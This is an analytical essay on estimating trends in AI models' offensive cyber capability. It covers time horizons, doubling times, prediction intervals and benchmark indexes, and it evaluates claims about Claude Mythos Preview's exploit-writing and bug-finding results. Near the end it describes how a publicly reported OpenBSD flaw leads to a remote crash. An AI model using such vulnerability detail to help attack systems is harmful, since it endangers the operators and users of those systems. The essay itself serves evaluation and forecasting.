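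Six tasks are also too few to establish the success rate at that length. If Mythos Preview could solve only 80% of all eight-to-twelve-hour tasks of this kind, it would still have a 26% chance of being able to solve all six in the suite. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for six successes in six tasks is 54% to 100%, and more attempts at the same tasks wouldn't narrow it.

The stated lengths of these tasks are also uncertain, because AISI has only a few human times for them. The longest tasks in any suite are the most likely to have exaggerated lengths, because some rank among the longest only because someone overestimated them. METR makes this point about its own suite, where it expects the error to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. Both models perform extremely well on the longest tasks AISI has, but a precise horizon for either would depend mostly on the shape of the curve beyond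 the longest task.

### Lyptus Research's series

Lyptus Research's study covers models from GPT-2 (2019) to early 2026. It draws on seven existing benchmarks, including CyBench and CyberGym, and on 291 tasks. Ten professional security experts helped calibrate how long those tasks take humans. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes the study's main result, a doubling time of 9.8 months over the whole period and 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

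The longer figure is easy to check. The 50% horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to roughly three hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6. That is about eight and a half doublings in seven years, or one every ten months.

Both doubling times come from the same study, so the choice of starting year alone nearly halves the result. Progress may have sped up around 2024, or early models, which could do almost no hacking, may be a poor guide to the later trend. Either way, a headline that compares one organisation's figure since 2019 with another's since 2024 would report an acceleration even if both had measured the same thing. AISI's two estimates need the same care, because changing the models or the period covered can change a doubling time even if the current pace stays the same.

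Clark also reports that the two newest closed models were above both of Lyptus's trend lines, with 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. GLM-5, the most recent open-weight model in the study, was 5.7 months behind the leading closed models. At the recent doubling time, that lag means a horizon about half as long.

### METR's software series

METR's main series covers software engineering and related work, with some cyber tasks. It has more tasks than AISI's suite, and METR has published more about its errors, so it is useful for studying how the method behaves near its limits.

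Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months for models from 2019 to early 2025. AISI used METR's later results to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

| Series | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, first estimate | Up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
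| AISI, cyber, second estimate | Late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, cyber | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR, software, original | 2019 to early 2025 | 50% | 7 months |
| METR, software, AISI's calculation | Since late 2024, without Mythos Preview | 80% | 4.2 months |

The three recent estimates, from 4.2 to 5.7 months, agree fairly well considering that they come from different tasks. They aren't fully independent, though, because all three organisations tested many of the same models with much the same method. A flaw in that method could affect every row.

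In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) reported expanding its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one. More long tasks help, but METR had timed humans on only five of the 31. By its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered the larger suite nearly saturated. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

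METR also found a mistake in its analysis, which it corrected on 3 March 2026. Its software had subtracted a penalty, β², from the quantity it was maximising. Such penalties can prevent overfitting, but this one favoured small values of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which still solves most of the long tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the 50% horizon was overestimated. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and usually changed those of older models less. It generally raised 80% horizons.

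A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at 4.2 months per doubling. It matters for estimating a particular model's horizon, but not much for estimating roughly when models will reach a given level. The correction also slows the measured trend slightly, because it reduces recent horizons more than old ones.

METR then tried other reasonable ways to analyse Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The 80% figures in the first two rows of the table below are calculated from the percentage changes METR gives.

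| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method after the correction | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | About 51 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 h | Over 2 h |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

Counting every short task as solved lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by three hours, even though it improves the model's results. This happens because the fitting procedure heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. The penalty for a failure is three times as large when the predicted success rate is 99.9% as when it is 90%. Failures on short tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, which lowers the predictions for short tasks and raises them for very long ones. Without those failures,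 the curve can be steeper, and it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. This means a few careless mistakes on easy tasks can raise a model's predicted success rate on tasks that take a whole working day.

The horizon fell on private tasks almost entirely because they exclude a handful of public machine-learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR treated the result as an example of how much a few tasks can change a horizon. The adjustment for errors in human times is very uncertain, because METR estimated it by adding more noise to the data, seeing how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to data without noise.

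Most of these results lie within METR's existing confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. In a January note on the method's limitations, published by METR (2026), the author likewise thought that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

Even the fall from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes is only about three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress on the trend. The best argument for taking doubling times seriously despite poor measurements of individual models is that when horizons grow severalfold each year, a 40% error changes the date of a milestone by only a few months. The argument holds for a trend over several years but is much weaker for the last model or two, where an error of that size can be as large as the improvement itself.

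### Ord's constant-failure-rate model

AISI reports 80% horizons for its cyber suite and Lyptus reports 50% horizons, so a reader may want to convert one into the other. Ord's constant-failure-rate model, from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives a simple rule for this. If the model is right, an agent's success rate halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% horizon is the half-life:

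success rate = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

This is the continuous version of multiplying together equal success rates for the 32 steps of a cyber range. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with an 80% chance on a one-hour task has a 64% chance on a two-hour task and a 51% chance on a three-hour one. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. More exactly, solving 0.5^(t/T₅₀) = 0.8 gives

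T₈₀/T₅₀ = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of it. Ord's rule also implies that an agent that completes a day's work half the time will complete two consecutive days' work only a quarter of the time.

When Ord proposed the model in 2025, the best agent in METR's data was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered this ratio of 0.25 close enough to the model's prediction of 0.32, given the noise in the data. Claude Opus 4.5 fits the model much less well. On METR's original suite, it had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR estimated 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. Opus 4.6 had a ratio of about 0.10 on the newer suite.

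Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-rate hypothesis in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

When k is 1, the failure rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When k is below 1, an agent is most likely to fail early, so it does worse on short tasks than under Ord's rule and better on very long ones. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for humans was about 0.37. The 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50% horizon, which is about 0.15 times for a typical model and 0.05 times for humans.

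Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 would correspond to a k of about 0.48, between the values for the typical model and for humans. Ord had expected a value like this, but Hamilton's fit gave Opus 4.5 about the same k as other models. Ord found this puzzling and suspected that the data for any one model were too noisy.

Errors in the human times may account for part of the gap. If some tasks labelled as 30 minutes really take four hours, a model will fail some tasks that seem short, which lowers its 80% horizon. METR's adjustment for such errors raises Opus 4.6's ratio from 0.10 to 0.17. Counting all the tasks under 15 minutes as solved would raise it to more than 0.2. The measured ratio therefore depends a good deal on mislabelled tasks and stray failures on short tasks, as well as on how the agent's success rate really falls with task length.

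A low ratio doesn't rule out a constant failure rate within each task either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same low ratio. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, such a mixture could produce any of METR's logistic curves with a slope β of 1 or less, which means a ratio of a quarter or less. Opus 4.5's ratio is therefore strong evidence against using one half-life for a whole suite, but weak evidence about whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works.

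There is no reliable rule for converting a time horizon at one success rate to a horizon at another, so estimates vary widely. Lyptus's 50% horizon of 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 converts to an 80% horizon of about an hour with Ord's ratio, but about 18 minutes with the ratio METR measured for Opus 4.5. The choice of curve matters even more at higher success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long with the Weibull curve as with METR's logistic curve, and that the data can't show which curve is right.

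The success rate can affect the trend as well as the level. In METR's original data, the doubling time was almost the same at both rates (212 days at 50% and 213 at 80%), and AISI's November estimate was 8 months for both. But between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the 50% horizon grew 4.9-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.8-fold. Those two models alone would give a doubling time of about 4 months at 50% and more than 10 months at 80%. Opus 4.5 was only average at the 80% level, so a curve through the best models at that level would rise faster. Two models are far too few to establish a trend, but they show how much a claim about one new model can depend on the success rate used.

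## Testing whether a new model departs from the trend

In May 2026, AISI said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its earlier cyber trends. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know what score the trend predicted for the new model and roughly how far models usually deviate from such predictions. The new model's score must also be in the same units as the trend, which rules out the cyber range results that get the most attention.

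### Why range results don't belong on a time-horizon chart

The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. This result alone does not show that Mythos Preview has a 20-hour horizon at a 30% success rate, and does not justify marking that figure on a chart that puts Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes.

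But a horizon describes how a model does across tasks of a given length, and The Last Ones is one task. Models tend to solve a given task almost always or almost never, so a result on one 20-hour task is a poor guide to other 20-hour tasks. The 20-hour figure is also an estimate, and in its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave a figure of "over 10 hours" for what appears to be the same range. If 10 hours were right, the point on the chart would drop by one doubling.

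The token budgets differ even more, by a factor of 40. Under the chart's limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview would almost certainly have scored zero out of ten, because no model had completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million.

Converting the result to a time horizon at the 80% success rate that AISI uses doesn't help. With METR's logistic curve and a slope of 1, a 30% success rate at 20 hours implies an 80% horizon of about two hours. A slope of 0.6 gives 29 minutes, and a slope of 2 gives six and a half hours. Even if the slope is 1, the 95% interval for three completions in ten attempts puts the 80% horizon anywhere from about 20 minutes to more than nine hours.

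AISI left the ranges out of its trend because it had only two of them, while its narrow suite had many tasks with human completion times. In July 2026, AISI still treated comparisons on ranges as weaker evidence. The two kinds of test gave different estimates of how far the open-weight model GLM-5.2 trailed closed models. On the narrow tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier, but on the range The Last Ones, it only matched one released almost seven months earlier.

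Range results can still show that one model did better than another on the same range, but fitting a trend to them is harder. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis of public test results from May 2026, found that no older model had completed The Last Ones, and that most of the older step counts came from fewer attempts or smaller budgets. But it also found that Opus 4.6 reached 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt, so the first completion was a smaller advance than the completion counts suggest.

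### Comparing a new model with the earlier trend

Suppose testers have measured five models on a narrow suite. They then test a sixth, released in month 15, and measure an 80% horizon of four hours.

| Release month | 80% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 9 minutes |
| 6 | 11 minutes |
| 9 | 12 minutes |
| 12 | 31 minutes |
| 15 (new model) | 4 hours |

An exponential curve fitted to the first five models has a doubling time of 4.7 months and predicts 40 minutes for month 15. The analyst should leave the new model out of this fit, because a model so far above the curve would raise it. With all six models, the doubling time falls to 3.0 months and the curve reaches 103 minutes at month 15, which shrinks the gap between the new model and the curve by more than half. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months avoids this problem because it dates from February, before AISI reported on Mythos Preview.

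For a fair comparison, the new model also needs the same token budget as the old ones. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, AISI concluded that the doubling rate depends partly on the budget and that progress looks much faster at higher budgets.

Even a model that followed the old trend wouldn't land on exactly 40 minutes. The analyst has only five models to place the curve with, and individual models scatter around it. A confidence interval for the curve allows only for the uncertainty about where it runs. A prediction interval for one new model allows for the scatter as well, so it is always wider. On a scale of doublings, it is

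prediction ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + d²/V)

Here s is the typical distance of the earlier models from the curve (0.39 doublings in the example), and n is the number of earlier models. The time from their average release date to the new model's release is d (9 months), and V is the sum of the squared times between each earlier model's release and that average date (90). The multiplier t is 3.18 for a 95% interval with five earlier models. Without the 1 under the square root, the formula gives the interval for the curve itself.

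In the example, the interval for the curve runs from 16 to 100 minutes and the prediction interval from 11 to 141 minutes. Four hours is outside both, so the new model is above the trend. If it had scored two hours, it would have been outside the interval for the curve but inside the prediction interval. Ordinary scatter could have explained that result, but an analyst who mistakenly used the interval for the curve would have reported a break in the trend.

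The formula assumes that the testers measured the new model about as precisely as the old ones. They usually can't do this for a model near the limit of the suite, so the analyst has to allow for the lower precision separately.

To express the gap in months, the analyst counts the doublings between the predicted and measured horizons and multiplies by the doubling time:

months ahead = log₂(measured/predicted) × doubling time

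Four hours is six times 40 minutes, or 2.6 doublings, which take about 12 months at 4.7 months per doubling. The hypothetical two-hour model would be more than seven months ahead but still compatible with the old trend, so a lead in months means little without an interval.

The calculation also needs an upper limit on the measured horizon, which a saturated suite can't provide. Suppose the new model solves nearly all the longest tasks, and the testers can conclude only that its horizon is at least two hours. They then know that it is at least seven months ahead of the central prediction, but not whether it is eight months ahead or thirty. AISI had this problem in May, when the upper error bars for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were very large. AISI called the excess substantial without giving a number of months.

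The analyst should then repeat the calculation, leaving out each earlier model in turn. In the example, which has five earlier models, the lead ranges from 10 to 18 months. With only four models left, the prediction interval also widens enough to include four hours in three of the five cases. Five earlier models are therefore barely enough to establish a departure from the trend, even when the result is six times the prediction.

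The trend's start date can matter just as much. The same 2.6 doublings equal 15 months at Lyptus Research's doubling time since 2024 and 25 months at its doubling time since 2019. A slower trend makes any given gap longer in months, and it usually lowers the prediction too. Someone who wants a new model to look extraordinary can therefore start the trend early, when progress was slow.

### One-off jump or faster trend

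Results from later models are needed to tell whether a jump marks the start of faster progress. If the four-hour measurement was a fluke, later models will return to the old curve. If it reflected a one-off jump, they will improve at the old rate from the new level. The last column below shows what to expect if progress has become twice as fast.

| Release month | Back to the old curve | One-off jump | Trend twice as fast |
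|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 hour | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| 21 | 1.6 hours | 10 hours | 23 hours |
| 24 | 2.5 hours | 15 hours | 57 hours |

The next model's result could show that the jump wasn't a fluke, but it probably couldn't show whether progress had sped up. Six hours and ten hours are only 0.6 doublings apart, which isn't much more than the usual scatter of 0.4. By month 24 the two paths are almost two doublings apart, so they are much easier to distinguish.

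The longest task in AISI's narrow suite takes 12 hours. Whether progress has sped up or stayed on trend, models would outgrow such a suite before the difference became clear. Testers who want to tell which has happened therefore need to start building longer tasks as soon as they see the first surprising result.

### Epoch AI's Cyber-ECI

Combining many suites is another way around the limits of a single one. Epoch AI did this in June 2026 with its Cyber-ECI, which merges about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score per model. It is a modified version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which does the same for general AI ability.

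The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. In its basic form, the method predicts that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Models don't all need to take the same tests. Suppose two benchmarks both have a steepness of 1. On one, model A scores 50% and model B scores 73%, which puts B one unit above A. On the other, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which puts C one unit above B. C is then two units above A, even though A and C never took the same test.

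| Kind of test | Benchmarks in the Cyber-ECI |
|---|---|
| Short exercises | AISI's four levels of narrow tasks, CyBench, InterCode-CTF, OpenAI's CTFs |
| Attacks with many steps | AISI's ranges, OpenAI's ranges, CyScenarioBench |
| Finding or exploiting particular weaknesses | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, CyberGym, CVE-Bench, SCONE-Bench, XBOW's web benchmark |
| Other skills | CTI-REALM (writing rules to detect attacks), NL2Bash (turning instructions into commands) |

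Most of the scores are success rates per attempt, but SCONE-Bench and OpenAI's CTFs and ranges use pass@k, and for AISI's ranges the index uses the average share of steps completed. Epoch AI read some values off published charts and took others from the developers' own reports. It couldn't confirm the details of XBOW's test.

Epoch AI compared each model's score with a straight line through the results since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Both intervals are above zero, so the index supports AISI's finding that both models beat the trend. But Epoch AI calls them confidence intervals and doesn't say whether they include the normal scatter of individual models. If they don't, they are too narrow for judging a single new model.

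Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from four inputs: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-Bench and AISI's ranges. It scored 100% on SCONE-Bench, which sets a minimum for its ability but no maximum. It also came close to saturating CyBench and CyberGym, so these two could add little to the lead. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits weaknesses, so the 7-month lead applies mainly to exploiting weaknesses, not to finding new ones.

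The Cyber-ECI includes AISI's suites, so it isn't an independent check on AISI's result. The narrow tasks enter as four separate benchmarks, and the ranges are one of the four inputs that contribute most to the index. If The Last Ones suited Mythos Preview unusually well, AISI's result and Epoch AI's would both be too high. The other three main inputs don't depend on AISI, so the agreement between the two results is still some evidence. Recalculating the index without AISI's suites would show how strong that evidence is.

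According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the analysis appeared in Gradient Updates, a series that gives its authors' views and not necessarily the organisation's.

### A much smaller estimate from earlier data

A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of the cyber trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead, with 90th percentiles of 2.6 and 4.8 months. Following much of the procedure above, it fitted a trend to record scores from before Mythos Preview for each benchmark with enough data, then calculated how many months ahead of the trend each new model was. It took the median across benchmarks and resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty.

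The two estimates for Mythos Preview differ partly because they are based on different versions of the model. The earlier analysis had AISI results only for the first checkpoint, and it had no results from ExploitBench or ExploitGym. Its strongest evidence against a large jump was CyberGym, where Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. But if CyberGym is essentially saturated, as Epoch AI suspects, even a much better model could not have scored much higher.

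The result also depends on how the benchmarks are combined. A median ignores the size of the largest gaps, so a model could make a huge advance on four of fifteen benchmarks without changing the median. The Cyber-ECI gives such advances more influence. Both methods are reasonable, but the median describes the typical benchmark, and a defender may care more about the few on which the model has learned to do something new.

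*How good is Mythos?* acknowledges that the bands on its charts cover only the uncertainty in the trend line. They correspond to the narrower interval in the worked example, so 2.6 months isn't a firm upper limit. For the version Anthropic gave its partners, Epoch AI's estimate is better because it includes results for that version and benchmarks on which the model still had room to improve, though the lead could still easily be 4 months or 12.

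### Selection effects

An analyst who looks for breaks in a trend after seeing the data will usually find one. A model that follows the trend still has a 2.5% chance of scoring above a 95% prediction interval. Across 20 independent benchmarks, the chance of at least one such score is about 40%. Analysts should choose the benchmark and the start date before seeing the new result, or report every combination they tried.

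How far a model appears to be ahead of the trend depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, *How good is Mythos?* puts Mythos Preview ten months ahead of the trend, mainly because scores had hardly moved for nearly a year, which left the trend line almost flat. On CyberGym, the same model was almost exactly on trend. Picking individual tasks would make it even easier to get a desired result, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10% to 30% of tasks, according to The Decoder.

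A trend drawn through the best models also tends to include measurements that are too high by chance. Suppose five models are equally capable and testers measure each horizon with a typical error of 0.4 doublings. The highest of the five results will be 0.47 doublings too high on average, or about two months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. This bias mostly cancels out if it is the same for every point on the trend. It doesn't cancel if testers now measure more models than they used to, because the highest of ten results is, on average, further above the true value than the highest of three.

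A trend made only of record-setting models also leaves out later models that fall short of the record, which are evidence that a jump was a one-off. Anthropic (2026) concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a May 2026 model, that the model didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, so a chart of records would omit it. If several more models fell short, the chart would show only a gap after the jump, and readers would still focus on the steep line leading up to it.

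Release dates cause a different error, because they show when a company chose to publish a model, not when the model became that capable. *How good is Mythos?* dated the other models by when they became generally available, but dated Mythos Preview by its system card because the public still couldn't use it four weeks later. Dating a model a month later shortens its lead by a month, so a lead of 7 months would be 5 if the model were dated two months later.

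Epoch AI's general index shows how uneven releases can look like changes of pace. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record in March 2025, three and a half months after OpenAI's o1, but gained only 2.0 points, about half the usual rate. OpenAI's o3 came out 16 days later and gained another 2.4 points, about two months of normal progress. Someone judging each release separately would have seen a slowdown and then a leap, but Epoch AI describes the whole period since September 2024 as a straight line.

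### General indexes and changes of slope

That line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason in text before answering. Comparing a model's lead on a cyber index with its lead on a general one helps to show whether a jump in cyber ability was part of a general jump. *How good is Mythos?* used Anthropic's published benchmarks to estimate that Mythos Preview was about one month ahead on Epoch AI's general index, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The estimate rose to two months, with a range of 0.3 to 4.5, after it replaced a flawed benchmark and added some missing ones. Both estimates are well below the 7 months on the Cyber-ECI, so Mythos Preview seems to have gained more in cyber than in general ability, although the ranges overlap.

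In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic measured the general trend differently, using its own version of the ECI with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It kept only Anthropic models that had set a new company record, split them into an early and a late period, and fitted a straight line to each. The slope ratio is the slope of the late line divided by the slope of the early one, so a ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast in the late period. Anthropic tried three split dates, one for each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

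A single jump can produce a spread like this. Suppose a company releases models at equal intervals, each one point better than the last, until the newest gains 4.3 points. Lines fitted from each of the three preceding models through the newest would be 2.0, 2.7 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier trend. If the rate of progress had instead doubled three models ago and stayed there, all three ratios would be about 2. Real releases are less regular, but Anthropic's wide range suggests that much of the bend came from the newest model.

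Anthropic checked for some of the selection effects. It recalculated the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break at release. It also removed groups of benchmarks and models. It considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, partly because few were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. It also didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue.

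Anthropic's explanation for the bend gives some reason to expect a one-off jump. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, with no significant help from AI. One research advance may improve a single generation of models without making the next advance come sooner. The public can't check Anthropic's explanation, though, because the company gave the fuller details only to external reviewers.

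The bend may also be specific to Anthropic. *How good is Mythos?* found that Mythos Preview was 5 to 7 months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's chart, but only about 1.6 months ahead after converting the scores to Epoch AI's scale and comparing them with all companies' models. A company slightly behind its rivals can speed up by catching up. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay that raises the possibility of a lasting acceleration, has a title that refers only to Anthropic's progress. Eight months of progress in two would put a model six months ahead of the trend, which is in line with Anthropic's chart but is weak evidence about the pace of the field.

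### What later models did to the cyber trend

The first model to follow Mythos Preview in the same family was Mythos 5, in June 2026. It completed 36.7% of runs on CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic described it as only modestly better at cyber tasks. This is roughly what we would expect if progress had returned to the old rate, but two months is too short to tell whether it has.

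Results from OpenAI's later models support the opposite conclusion. On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, its hardest range, and described the results as evidence of a rapid advance in cyber capability since April. These results at least make it unlikely that the spring measurements were a fluke, since later models did things that AISI had never seen a model do. But like the results on The Last Ones, they come from a single range that isn't on the time-horizon chart, and an earlier model's failure there can't show how close it was to having the required ability.

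AISI's forecasts are more useful evidence of the pace because AISI made them before it knew the results. According to Engadget, it had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, also reports that cyber progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them during the year. One unusual model could cause a single missed forecast. A faster trend would cause repeated misses in the same direction, but so would forecasters starting out too cautious and adjusting too slowly.

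Nobody has yet calculated a new doubling time from this, and AISI's posts through the end of October 2026 do not update its May estimate. A new estimate would require testing Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and the Astra models at the same token budget, on tasks long enough that each model sometimes fails.

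## Judging the claims made for Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it wrote that the model "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills". Epoch AI pointed out that these skills were finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. AISI reported a step up "in a landscape where cyber performance was already rapidly improving". AISI's claim is more modest and mostly about different skills, because it had tested short hacking exercises and attacks on simulated networks.

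Much of the argument from April to June went wrong because people used evidence about one ability to dispute a claim about another. Finding a vulnerability means discovering a flaw that an attacker could use. Writing an exploit means turning a flaw into working code that, for example, runs the attacker's commands. Carrying out a whole attack means linking many steps together, as on AISI's ranges. A model could improve a lot at one of these and hardly at all at the others.

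### Writing exploits

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, five attempts at each of 50 known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview produced a working exploit 181 times and Opus 4.6 did so twice.

Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* lists three caveats to that result. Every attempt started from a known crash, the test left out Firefox's sandbox and other defences, and nobody has independently replicated Anthropic's work. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises commentators who repeated the 72% success rate without mentioning the missing defences. The essay is right that 72% is not the chance of breaking into a Firefox user's computer. But the defences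 were missing for both models, so this doesn't explain why one succeeded about 90 times as often as the other.

Two benchmarks from university researchers provide a check on Anthropic's own test. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Comparison | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 250 attempts | 181 exploits | Opus 4.6: 2 | Browser sandbox removed |
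| ExploitBench, 41 bugs in Chrome's V8 engine | 21 bugs | Other models with the same scaffold: 0 | V8's sandbox on |
| ExploitGym, 898 vulnerabilities | 157 exploits | Opus 4.6: 15 | Off |

The ExploitBench figure counts a bug if any of six attempts succeeded, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. But the other models also had six attempts and never took full control. One further entry, which used a proprietary scaffold, succeeded on 2 of the 41 bugs. On ExploitGym, a success counted only if the model used the flaw it was given. If successes through other flaws also count, the totals rise to 226 and 36, and Mythos Preview's lead shrinks from about tenfold to about sixfold.

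Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, but ExploitBench's developers checked the results and the records of the attempts. One of the developers, Seunghyun Lee, recognised the approach used in one of Mythos Preview's exploits. He had discussed it with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same bug, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known ones depended on luck.

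SCONE-Bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts, provides less evidence about Mythos Preview than the model's perfect score suggests. The score, which Epoch AI used in its cyber index, came from an updated version with only 12 contracts instead of the original 405. For 12 successes out of 12, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 74% to 100%. Mythos Preview also stole $15 million more in simulation than the next-best model, largely because it was the only one to exploit every contract. Only one other model could exploit a contract called truebit, and no other model could exploit one called makina.

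### Finding vulnerabilities

Carlini and colleagues tested whether Mythos Preview could find flaws that nobody had reported, partly because it had nearly saturated their benchmarks. A model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. They put the program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and pointed each run at a different file. Another run then checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

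Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings, in a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The discovery proves that Mythos Preview can find such flaws, but a tester would have to give an older model the same thousand runs to show that Mythos Preview is better at finding them.

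Anthropic came closer to that comparison with a test on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. It ran each model once on each entry point and graded the worst crash the model caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, and Mythos Preview caused 595, slightly more than twice as many. The older models never reached the top level, complete control of the program. Mythos Preview reached it ten times, or at only about one entry point in 700.

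Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark that measured discovery in source code alone. The closest was a later version of this test, on which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 61.5% of the time.

XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, tested Mythos Preview at Anthropic's invitation, using XBOW's own benchmark of web applications. Ziegler (2026) reported in *Mythos for Offensive Security* that the model missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models could read the source code. If Opus 4.6 had missed 20 vulnerabilities in a set of 100, a 42% reduction would leave about 12. XBOW counted a vulnerability only if the system found a working way to exploit it, so the test measured some exploit writing as well as discovery.

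XBOW found that Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 modestly when both models took the same number of actions and by a large margin when both produced the same number of output tokens. At equal estimated cost, Mythos Preview was no longer the best, because XBOW expected it to cost five times as much per token as an Opus model. Ziegler concluded that running GPT-5.5 for longer would often be the better choice. XBOW sells tools for testing live websites and also stressed that a model needs such tools, but its figures for Mythos Preview don't depend on that opinion.

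### Recognising a bug and finding one

The most widely repeated objection came from AISLE, another company that uses AI to find vulnerabilities. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models the code containing two of Anthropic's showcased bugs. All eight spotted a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD. One of them, the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b, also worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw.

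The OpenBSD flaw shows how much a hint can matter. It is in the code that keeps track of which data have reached the other computer. To understand it, a model has to notice three things:

- The code checks the end of a range of data that the other computer reports, but not the start.
- A start value about two billion away from the expected one makes a subtraction overflow, so the code treats the value as both too low and too high.
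- In that supposedly impossible state, the code deletes the only entry in a list and then tries to attach a new entry to it, which crashes the machine.

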